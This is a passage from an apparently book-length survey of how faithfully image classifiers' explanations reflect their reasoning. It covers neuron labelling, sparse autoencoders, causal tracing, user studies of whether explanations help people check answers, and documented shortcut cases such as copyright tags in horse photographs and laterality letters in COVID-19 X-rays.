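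A unit's "whiskers" label is a hypothesis, and it could mislead in two ways. The unit may respond to something that accompanies whiskers, such as the shape of a muzzle, or to thin pale lines of any kind. Or it may respond to whiskers but have no influence on the "cat" score. A person can test what activates the unit by showing the network new pictures. To test its influence, they have to switch the unit off while the network processes a photograph of a cat, or on while it processes a photograph without one, and see whether the score changes.

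Redundancy complicates these tests, as it does tests with edited photographs. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) looked for units (also called neurons) that helped predict whether a model's answer would be right. Switching off the top five in LLaVA-1.5 lowered its accuracy at identifying objects by 8.3 percentage points. Two other models lost no more than one point when the researchers destroyed about half the values in an important layer. So if switching off the "whiskers" unit changes nothing, the classifier may still have been using it, with other units able to take over.

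### Sentences built from ten neurons

Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, turn labelled neurons into written explanations. Their system works on a finished CNN without retraining it:

1. A method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the class score back through the network and picks the ten neurons that contributed most.
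2. A labelling program, MILAN, describes each neuron from the training pictures that activate it strongly.
3. The system divides the photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and notes where each neuron was active.
4. GPT-4 writes this up as a short text.

For a photograph labelled "lakeside", the text mentioned water in the lower half, "volcanoes and mountains" in the upper half, walkways at the bottom, and items with straight features.

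To test these explanations, people read them and chose up to five neurons from a list of MILAN's labels. The researchers switched those neurons off and ran the classifier again. In other tests, people covered the parts of the photograph that the explanation mentioned, or covered everything else. The table shows the percentage of times the classifier's label changed, both for these explanations and for those from an image-captioning system and one that answers questions about pictures.

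| Intervention | Captioning | Question answering | Ten neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the chosen neurons (higher is better) | 20 | 19 | 66 |
| Cover the parts mentioned (higher is better) | 50 | 60 | 88 |
| Cover everything else (lower is better) | 80 | 84 | 66 |

The first row is encouraging because the words led readers to neurons that mattered. But the comparison favours the new system because its texts are based on the same labels that readers had to choose from, so a reader who has just seen "water" in the text will look for "water" on the list. In two out of three cases in the last row, the parts mentioned were not enough to keep the label.

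The classifier was also weak, labelling only 41.4 per cent of the photographs correctly. GPT-4 added something unsupported in 8 per cent of the texts and left something out in 44 per cent, though its instructions asked it to summarise. Wojciechowski and colleagues say their explanations are not completely faithful, since both LRP and MILAN make mistakes. The label "volcanoes" may be one of these mistakes. A neuron that responds to any steep slope against the sky could have got that label because the training pictures that activated it most strongly happened to show volcanoes. Switching it off might well change the classifier's answer from "lakeside" to something else, but that wouldn't mean the classifier had relied on volcanoes.

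### Swapping states between two inputs

In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) train an explainer to imitate a classifier's internal workings. Their system is for classifiers that take a picture with text, such as a meme. An encoder turns the picture and text into a list of numbers, and a small network called the head chooses a class from that list.

The explainer receives the same list. GPT-2, a language model, writes an explanation from it, and another component turns GPT-2's output back into a list of numbers. A copy of the head then chooses a class. Training is meant to make the explanation resemble ones written by people (or by GPT-4o, for memes). It is also meant to make the copy choose the same class as the original head, have similar weights, and react in the same way when someone tampers with the two heads.

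The last of these goals uses swaps. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues illustrate one with made-up numbers, for a task in which the classifier decides whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open:

1. Both heads process a first example. One unit has the value 0.67 in the original head, and the matching unit has 0.37 in the copy.
2. Both heads process a second example, but with the two values from the first example written over the units' own.
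3. The original now gives the three classes probabilities of 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20. The copy gives them 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31.
4. Training adjusts the explainer to reduce the difference. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure used earlier for the nursing candidates, is 0.083 here. (The paper gives 0.036 because it uses base-10 logarithms.)

If the heads react similarly to many such swaps, the copy probably computes the class in much the same way as the original, rather than just reaching the same answers. In actual training, each step swaps a random 20 per cent of the units.

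In the main test, the researchers shift the encoder's numbers until the classifier changes its answer, then check whether the explainer's answer changes to match. The score, out of 100, also falls if the explainer often produces text that names no class. Across four classifiers and three datasets, the full system scored between 25 and 81 and beat versions trained without swaps in 10 of 12 cases. In the worst case, a meme classifier, only 17 per cent of the explainer's outputs named a class.

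However, these scores are based on comparing answers, not reasons. In one example, a classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a storm was going on in a photograph, and CAuSE generated the explanation "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues count this explanation as faithful because it keeps the classifier's answer, and suggest that it may reveal a shortcut. Testing this would require showing the classifier the same scene in colour.

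The design has a weakness that resembles leakage in concept bottleneck models. The copy of the head receives a summary of the raw scores that GPT-2 gave to every word in its vocabulary, including the words it didn't write. The copy doesn't receive the finished sentence, so the scores can carry the information needed to imitate the classifier while the visible words describe something else. Only the training to imitate human-written explanations directly ties the words to their ordinary meanings, and the people who wrote those explanations had no access to the classifier's reasons.

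Some failures look like an explainer repeating familiar phrases. CAuSE's explanation for an antisemitic meme was that it was offensive because it promoted negative stereotypes about Muslims. For a racist meme, the explanation was only that the meme was offensive. When a classifier was nearly undecided (a probability of 0.52) about whether a picture contradicted the sentence "Dog chasing a squirrel", the explanation hedged with "Either" and then became incoherent. Two people rated 150 explanations from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). For how well it justified the classifier's output, CAuSE averaged 2.49, compared with 2.29 for the version trained only to imitate people's explanations. CAuSE was slightly less fluent than that version.

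### One feature on a blank picture

Labelling single neurons became less popular because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, which Anthropic (2023) cites, is a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. If the explanation "It has a cat's face" rests on such a neuron, the neuron may be responding to the front of a car instead. The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts.

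A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the first network's list of numbers, z, as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

z ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each entry d is a fixed pattern across many neurons, b is a fixed offset, and each a is the strength of one pattern in the current picture. Training forces nearly all strengths to be zero, so a few patterns have to account for each picture. Researchers call the patterns features and hope that each one stands for a single concept, such as whiskers. But the autoencoder doesn't name its features, so they need labels just as neurons do.

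In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) labeled features without using photographs. They trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on the image encoders of two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. To label a feature, they gave the model a plain white image, added the feature's pattern to the encoder's numbers at every position, and asked the model what it saw. The label is therefore based on how the feature changes the model's output, whereas the usual method relies on what activates the feature.

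In one case, the usual method, based on the photographs that activated a feature most strongly, gave it the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". With the feature switched on in a blank image, the model described a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries. The feature evidently represented branches, and the label mentioned a bird because birds sit on them. A feature for sofas could be labelled "cat" in the same way.

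The researchers tested each label by having an image generator draw pictures from it and measuring how strongly the feature responded. The table shows the probability that a picture drawn from the label activates the feature more than a random photograph does, where 0.5 is chance. The second and third methods used five photographs with the active regions highlighted.

| Source of the label | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
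|---|---|---|
| Feature switched on in a blank image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top photographs | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Top photographs, with the feature also switched on | 0.838 | 0.833 |

The blank image alone gave the worst labels on this test. This isn't very surprising, because a white picture with one feature present everywhere is unlike anything in the training data, and the model has to describe a strange state. But random patterns of the same size did considerably worse, so the labels do depend on the feature.

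Combining the two sources helped, but the combined method still often gave animal labels to background features. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the overlap between label and active region differed most between the first two methods. In each model, the usual method, which uses highlighted photographs, gave an animal label to 125 features that the blank-image method identified as background. The combined method did so for 116 in one model and 117 in the other. Hiding everything outside the active regions reduced the usual method's count from 125 to 23 for Gemma 3 and 19 for InternVL3. But for Gemma 3 it also lowered the score in the table's second row to 0.723.

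### Where in the picture the answer comes from

Causal tracing looks for the internal values that carry an answer. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, applied it to CLIP and to several larger vision-language models in August 2026. With CLIP, they measured how well a picture matched a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt", in three runs. The clean run used the original picture, and the corrupted run used a version with added noise. The patched run used the noisy picture too, but with the internal value for one patch, at one layer, copied over from the clean run. The effect of that value is the share of the lost match that it restores:

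effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the match is 0.30 for the clean picture, 0.20 for the noisy one and 0.27 after patching, the effect is 0.7.

If CLIP relied on the lady to recognise her, the influential patches should lie on her. Across 100 samples, the correlation between a patch's effect and its overlap with the object was only 0.062. Several of the most influential patches in CLIP did not touch the object. In the larger models, the average correlations were between −0.02 and 0.09, though Kumar S and colleagues describe the evidence from these models as preliminary.

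One of the paper's examples, a patch with an effect of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049 with the object's box, is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper defines overlap as the shared area divided by the total area that the patch and box cover together. A small patch entirely inside a box twenty times its size would therefore have an overlap of only 0.05. This patch may have been inside the box, so the patches with no overlap are better evidence.

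Even those don't prove that CLIP ignored the lady. A vision transformer passes information between patches at every layer, so the value stored for a patch of wall can contain information about her shirt. But the correlation was also low in the earliest layers, where less mixing has taken place, and mixing can't easily explain that. For the cat, mixing means that a bright muzzle or sofa in a map of internal values doesn't establish which part of the photograph supplied the information.

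### Does each neuron have one job?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons can be understood directly. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had earlier helped to make the case against single neurons. The essay covers image and language models, and Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis. Early researchers found almost no neurons they could easily interpret in the last layer of Inception v1. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 per cent are easy to interpret in a version with an improved architecture and the same size and training data.

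The neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape they share, according to a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article in *Media Monitor* (2026). If that's right, the neuron detects a single feature, and the network's features are less mixed together than people feared. But "It has a V shape" would still be a poor stated reason for calling something a cat, and "It has a cat's face" would misdescribe what the neuron detects.

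Most of the follow-up evidence concerns language models, so it doesn't directly show how a photograph classifier works. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, published in January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output, and tested their ideas by switching neurons off. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

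One example is a neuron whose output is the name "John" for two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly, and predictable. Their sparsity figures come from one language model, as inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Inneratom-ai tested 23 open language models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. If image models behave similarly, a list of three features will leave out more in larger models, however clear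 each neuron is.

Other researchers are unconvinced by the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings.

### A real effect with a loose label

Suppose a tester switches off a unit labelled "whiskers" and the cat score drops from 0.93 to 0.70. The unit clearly affected the score, but it might have been responding to the muzzle or to scratches on the sofa, so the test doesn't show that the classifier relied on the whiskers.

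A tester can check whether a visible feature affects the score through a particular unit by combining an edited photograph with a patched run. The tester first removes the whiskers from the picture. Suppose the score falls from 0.93 to 0.75 and the unit's activation falls too. The tester then reruns the edited picture with the unit set back to its original value, and the score rises to 0.90. Restoring the unit has recovered 0.15 of the 0.18 lost, which is good evidence that the whiskers affected the score mainly through this unit. Wojciechowski and colleagues ran experiments similar to each half of this test, but separately. They switched neurons off, and they also covered parts of photographs, after which an average of 78 per cent of the neurons in an explanation were different. Neither experiment shows that a particular visible feature changed the label through a particular neuron.

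Even a successful result would hold only for that photograph. If the unit also responds to grass stems, "It has whiskers" may correctly explain the score for a cat on a carpet but not for a cat or rabbit in a field. If the unit detects thin pale lines in general, the whiskers did raise the score, but only as one example of such lines. A user who reads "whiskers" would expect the classifier to distinguish them from straw. The clean edit is also as hard to make as before.

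## Studies of whether explanations help people check a classifier

Most people who use a classifier can't switch off its units or edit photographs cleanly. They have only the picture, the label and the stated reason. They may want to know whether the label is right, or whether the classifier chose it for the stated reason. If the stated reason is a grebe's red eyes, a person can use the eyes to confirm the label even if the classifier relied on the water around the bird. Someone deciding whether to use the classifier on next year's photographs needs to know that it relied on the water.

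### What DARPA planned to measure

Gunning's slides for applicants list five groups of measures:

- User satisfaction: how clear and useful people rate the explanation.
- Mental model: whether people understand single decisions and the system as a whole, and can predict what it will do.
- Task performance: whether the explanation improves people's own decisions.
- Trust: whether people go on to trust and use the system appropriately.
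- Correctability, for "extra credit": whether people can identify and correct errors.

Predicting what the system will do comes closest to a test of faithfulness. A false account of the system can satisfy people, and a fact about grebes can improve their decisions, but neither is much use for predicting an odd mistake. The match isn't perfect, though. Anyone who knows that a classifier is accurate can predict "cat" for a cat photograph, and the words "fur, whiskers, and claws" give the label away. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which people predict the output for an altered input, as language models did in the automated tests of written explanations. (Its subtitle warns that language models standing in for people can bypass the explanations.)

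Gunning and Aha planned to compare a system that explains itself with the same system giving partial explanations or none, and with a conventional system. They did not list a condition with convincing but false explanations. Such a condition would have helped answer Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that better performance doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

The programme ended in 2021, after studies with about 12,700 participants. Matt Turek, Gunning's successor, listed the main lessons in the slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*. People prefer systems that explain their decisions. Explanations improve performance only when the task is hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them can make performance worse. They help more when the AI is wrong, especially in unusual cases. None of the lessons concerns whether the explanations accurately described the systems. The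 programme's managers also concluded that different users need different explanations, and that the field still lacked established measures of whether an explanation works.

Two of Turek's examples involve checking a model. In one, radiologists looked at chest X-rays that an algorithm had classified for a collapsed lung, along with example images chosen to explain the classification. They could predict the algorithm's output better than they could predict whether the lung had collapsed. Turek gives no figures, so it isn't clear how much the example images helped.

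The other example is about poisoned classifiers, which someone has tampered with so that a small trigger in a picture causes a wrong label. A tool generated altered pictures that hinted at possible triggers, and people then tested the triggers they suspected. The tool let people intervene, which a written reason does not. As of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than the automated detectors alone.

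### Predicting the mistakes of an image classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran the "what will it do" test with 1,150 people. Each person studied five photographs with the classifier's labels and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the classifier's labels for seven new photographs, shown without heatmaps because those could give the labels away. Everyone did this three times. One group never saw heatmaps, and another saw heatmaps that marked whatever stands out in a picture and had nothing to do with the classifier.

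In the first of three tasks, a classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confused. Half the labels shown for the huskies, wolves and foxes were wrong, so knowing about animals didn't help.

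The table shows the percentage of labels that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three tests.

| Heatmaps during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Uninformative | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Plain gradient | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| SmoothGrad | 74 | 85 | 56 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |

The husky result is good evidence that an explanation can help people understand a classifier. It is more encouraging than the ratings people gave the dog classifiers with planted cues. None of the six methods in the study helped people on the foxes.

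Colin and colleagues found that a common faithfulness measure, similar to comprehensiveness, didn't predict which heatmaps would be useful. If anything, the relation was slightly negative. The visual similarity between the two classes' highlighted regions was a better predictor. A heatmap can show that a fox's ears mattered, but not whether the classifier responded to their pointed tips or their broad base.

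A sentence could supply that detail, so named features may have an advantage here. But Colin and colleagues did not test sentences, and their analysis covers only six methods and three tasks, which differ in many other ways. The automated tests of language models' written explanations gave mixed results, and Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from the explanations of models they had not trained for the task.

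### Better decisions or more agreement

Many studies have reported that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in eight of them the AI alone was more accurate than people using it. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time. When the AI is that much better than people, even a worthless explanation will raise their accuracy if it makes them agree with the AI more often.

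The researchers therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

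On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw highlights explaining the answer were right 88 per cent. On the other tasks too, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily see most of the AI's mistakes on the book reviews and learned to rely on it less. That might also account for Turek's lesson that explanations help more when an AI is wrong.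 They may do so mainly when people can recognise the mistake.

The logic questions are especially relevant to reasons written in sentences. The researchers found no automatic method that could write reasonable explanations, so they condensed those in a test-preparation book and wrote supporting arguments for the remaining answer options themselves. The interface showed the argument for whichever answer the AI had picked. These arguments were unrelated to how the AI chose its answer, but they still made people more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

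Satisfaction was also a poor guide to accuracy. One version showed a single argument when the AI was confident and arguments for its top two answers when it was not. On the logic questions, 63 per cent of people who used this version called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups' accuracy was almost the same.

### Reasons that make an answer easy to check

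Two of the same researchers later proposed an explanation for such results. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. An AI claims that there is a way through and draws the path. Finding a path is slow, but tracing one takes seconds, so the person can accept the answer if the path works and search for one if it doesn't. (A faulty path doesn't prove that the maze has no solution.)

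The gain can be large even with a poor AI. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, the person alone is right with probability h, and the explanation always reveals whether the AI is right. The person accepts the right answers and solves the rest:

accuracy together = a + (1 − a) × h

If a person recognised every correct answer from the AI and answered the rest themselves, an AI that is right 10 per cent of the time and a person who is right 80 per cent of the time would together score 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82. For the beer reviews, the same calculation gives 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.82 = 0.97, if people did as well on the AI's mistakes as on other reviews. The actual figure was 89 per cent, because highlighted words aren't enough to show whether a review is positive. A film review, for example, can praise the special effects in its opening sentence and call the film terrible at the end.

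Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed verification. In 21, people using the AI did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In three, they did, but they also did so without explanations. The remaining five were the only ones in which explanations allowed verification, and in all five, people using the AI outperformed both. The tasks in these five included mazes, trivia questions and questions about long texts. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, which may have made the match closer. Still, the results fit the idea that explanations help when they allow verification better than the idea that explanations help in general.

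By this standard, "It has fur, whiskers, and claws" is nearly useless to a person looking at the photograph, because anyone who can find the whiskers can already see the cat. "It has red eyes" is much more useful to a beginner with a field guide. Fok and Weld say that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability, and that an unfaithful explanation is good enough if it lets the person confirm the answer. They accept that faithful explanations may help people find faults in a model or predict how it will perform on new data.

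An explanation can sometimes also expose a bad decision, such as when a system diagnoses lung cancer but highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld expect this to help only rarely, because a model can make a mistake for a believable reason and can also be right when its explanation is wrong. In the second case, the doctor either rejects a correct diagnosis or has to start again from the scan.

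*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) also found that explanations helped people judge answers, in this case whether a post was misinformation. A language model wrote the explanations from cues in the post's content and social context. These cues describe the post, so they can be useful whether or not they influenced the AI's verdict.

### How a more convincing reason can do harm

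Convincing explanations are a useful sign only if they accompany right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a classifier is right 84 per cent of the time, and a clumsy explanation system produces convincing reasons for 80 per cent of the right labels but only 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The probability that a label with a convincing reason is right is then

(0.84 × 0.80) / (0.84 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.30) = 0.93

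A more fluent system might produce convincing reasons for 95 per cent of the right labels and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. The same calculation then gives a probability of 0.85 that a label with a convincing reason is right, hardly better than the 0.84 a user could have assumed without reading the reasons. A user who accepts every label with a convincing reason would accept 90 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with 30 per cent for the less fluent system.

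Checking the named features against the picture doesn't necessarily stop a person from trusting a wrong label. A dog labelled "cat" also has fur, whiskers and claws, so a person who checks for them may become more confident in the label than someone who was given no reason.

Studies of recent language models have also found this misplaced trust. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the probability that an answer is wrong when a user has judged it right. People who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning judged 64.5 per cent of its answers to be right, and 41.9 per cent of those were wrong. Both the reasoning and explanations written after the answer led people to accept more answers. False trust was lowest when people saw points for and against the answer. The rates depend on how many wrong answers the researchers included, so they don't show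 how often false trust occurs in ordinary use.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in chains of reasoning and found that people's trust was mainly related to whether they agreed with the conclusion. People also accepted reasoning with missing steps when they thought the steps were too obvious to mention. People who do this are unlikely to check whether an explanation that lists fur, whiskers and claws omits something else the classifier used, such as a sofa in the picture.

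One proposed remedy is to explain why the AI might be wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, compares explanations that justify a verdict with ones that describe the system's uncertainty. Its researchers expected the second kind to reduce over-reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also compares the two kinds and reports that they did not differ in the expected ways. Participants said they used the explanations more when the AI was right (55.5 per cent) than when it was wrong (48.1 per cent), a small difference in the right direction. Some reported finding mistakes by comparing the explanation with the evidence, while others found the explanations confusing.

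### When people cannot see the picture

Blind people who ask a vision-language model about a photograph can't check whether it shows the whiskers the model names. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores could partly replace this check for users who can't see the image.

Their first score, visual fidelity, measures whether the details in an explanation are in the picture. A language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the street busy with traffic?", and a vision-language model answers them from the picture:

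visual fidelity = number of "yes" answers / number of questions

The other score, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation rules out the alternatives. A program hides any mention of the possible answers in the explanation, and a further model estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each answer:

contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all the answers

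In one example, a model had to say what time of day a photograph showed. It chose "noon", but the right answer was "afternoon". Its explanation mentioned the position of the sun and a clock, but not the time on the clock. Only half the details in the explanation matched the photograph, so visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation's support for "noon" scored 0.98, but its support for "afternoon" scored 0.72, so contrastiveness was 0.57.

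One score corresponds to the claim that the features are present, and the other to the claim that they are distinctive. If "fur, whiskers, and claws" supported cat, fox and rabbit equally, its contrastiveness would be 1/3. Neither score tests whether the model relied on the features, because a model that guessed "cat" and then generated "slit pupils" as an explanation could get full marks on both.

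In the main experiment, people judged whether a model's answers were right, without seeing the pictures. They could also say they were unsure, and accuracy here excludes those responses. Half of the 100 answers were wrong, and each group made 300 judgements.

| Shown with the explanation | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1 | 60.7 | 14.0 |
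| A random score | 59.9 | 50.7 | 18.0 |
| Visual fidelity | 62.9 | 58.7 | 10.0 |
| Contrastiveness | 64.1 | 56.7 | 8.7 |
| The two multiplied together | 70.2 | 45.3 | 8.7 |

The combined score reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 15.4 percentage points. A random number reduced it by 10 points, so much of the combined score's effect may come from people being more cautious. But the random number also made people reject more right answers and barely changed their accuracy, while the combined score made them reject fewer right answers and improved their accuracy.

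A follow-up experiment tested the effect of the explanations alone. Seven groups saw the answer first, then the explanation, then a score or a description of what had passed the checks. On average, people were unsure about 71 per cent of the answers before reading the explanation and 24 per cent afterwards. When they did make a judgement, their accuracy barely changed, from 59 to 60 per cent. They did better than chance on many answers they had been unsure about, so the explanations probably carried some information, but most of these new judgements rested on weak evidence.

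He and colleagues also showed people the combined score under other names, for example presenting it as visual fidelity alone. This made little difference, so people seem to have responded to the number rather than to what it measured. On photographs taken by blind people, descriptions of which details had passed or failed the check raised accuracy from 59.4 to 69.1 per cent, compared with 64.7 per cent for the visual fidelity number.

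In the main experiment, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small and now old model, gave the answers, and the much stronger GPT-4o did the checking. On the 500 questions from which the researchers drew the 100, LLaVA was right 69.6 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 91.0 per cent, so a user with access to both would do better to ask GPT-4o the original question. When GPT-4o checked its own explanations, the combined score still separated right from wrong answers on those questions, but it failed on the photographs taken by blind people. He and colleagues attribute this failure mainly to a strict answer key, which counted "downtown Toronto" as wrong for a picture of tall buildings in a city.

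## Wrong reasons found in systems in use, and the legal duty to give true ones

The researchers who planted tags in X-rays knew what a correct explanation had to reveal. Outside such experiments, shortcuts get into training data by accident, and someone has to notice them. In two of the best-documented cases, the classifiers did well on the usual tests. Both were research models, not commercial products, but one came from a standard benchmark and the other copied published systems for diagnosing COVID-19.

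### The copyright tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the small patterns in a picture as a list of numbers. Both were tested on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses. The network's average precision, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks pictures of a class above the rest, was 81.6 per cent, and the Fisher vector classifier's was 80.5 per cent.

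The researchers made the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Wojciechowski and colleagues later used to pick neurons. The network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's was brightest on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. The researchers then found similar tags in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Many of the others came from riding competitions, and in those the older classifier responded to the hurdles.

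To confirm the fault, the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The older classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older classifier labelled it a horse.

The researchers used the heatmap to see where to look, then edited images to show that the tag mattered. This was a favourable case for a heatmap because the tag was small, had sharp edges and plainly wasn't part of a horse. Heatmaps also did best with visible tags in experiments by Adebayo and colleagues. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that in extreme cases an explanation of a single test image can expose such a fault.

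The network had its own shortcut, which a single image wasn't enough to expose. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the margins by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane photographs this usually produced a plain blue strip of sky, which the network learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. People inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this, and found it only after a program grouped heatmaps with similar patterns. Changing how the margins were filled then strongly affected the network's output.

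### Chest X-rays and the letters in the corner

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks using the same approach as in several recent publications. Their 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from one US hospital, while the 408 with COVID-19 came mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to help separate the patients, even a difference unrelated to their lungs.

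Suspicion arose in this case because the networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their performance on outside X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, and so did the original ones when the researchers counted X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of disease. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the American collection, although the Spanish images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region.

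Heatmaps often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, as well as arrows and the edges of the image, which suggested that the networks were using these features. The researchers also trained an image generator to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it, and the reverse. The generator changed the letters and the borders, but also the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease.

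To test the letters' effect, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. In the pair they show, the swap raised the log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 for the healthy patient, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered them by 5.63 for the patient with COVID-19. Because pasting anything into an X-ray might change the network's output, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these raised the healthy patient's log-odds more than the letters did, and none lowered the other patient's more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image raised the log-odds by 6.57, again more than nearly all random patches did.

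When the study was published, the Allen School (2021), the researchers' computer science school, said that the models ignored clinically significant signs. The 2020 results don't fully support this, because some heatmaps did highlight the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for a minority of the models' performance.

They also warn that testing on an outside dataset can fail to reveal a shortcut. Networks can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray almost as well in new hospitals as in the original ones. If men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex as a clue and remain accurate in the new hospitals. Patient positioning also differed in a similar way in the American and Spanish collections, so shortcuts may also explain some of the performance that networks kept on outside data.

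### Faults that nobody has found

Known cases show that this kind of fault occurs in classifiers with good scores, but they can't show how often. The number of known faults depends on two unknown quantities:

faults found ≈ faults that exist × chance of finding one

Ten known faults would mean about twenty in total if people usually find half of them, but about a thousand if they find one in a hundred. Experiments with planted cues can estimate the chance of finding a fault for one cue and one method, but the results vary too much to give a general figure.

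The faults that people find are also unusually easy to recognize. A copyright tag is obvious once someone points it out, yet Lapuschkin and colleagues report that the tags in this benchmark went undetected for almost a decade. A trace of image compression would be harder to notice and name. But published cases could also make shortcuts seem more common than they are. DeGrave and colleagues chose a field whose training data were almost ideal for producing shortcuts, and a check that finds nothing wrong is less likely to be published. To estimate the real rate, researchers would need a random sample of classifiers in use and a test with a known chance of missing a fault.

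### Reasons for refusing credit

A wrong reason for a horse label does little harm, but someone given a wrong reason for being refused a loan may spend a year correcting the wrong thing. Lenders have long used scoring systems to assess applicants, and some now use complex machine-learning models to estimate the risk of default from records such as late payments.

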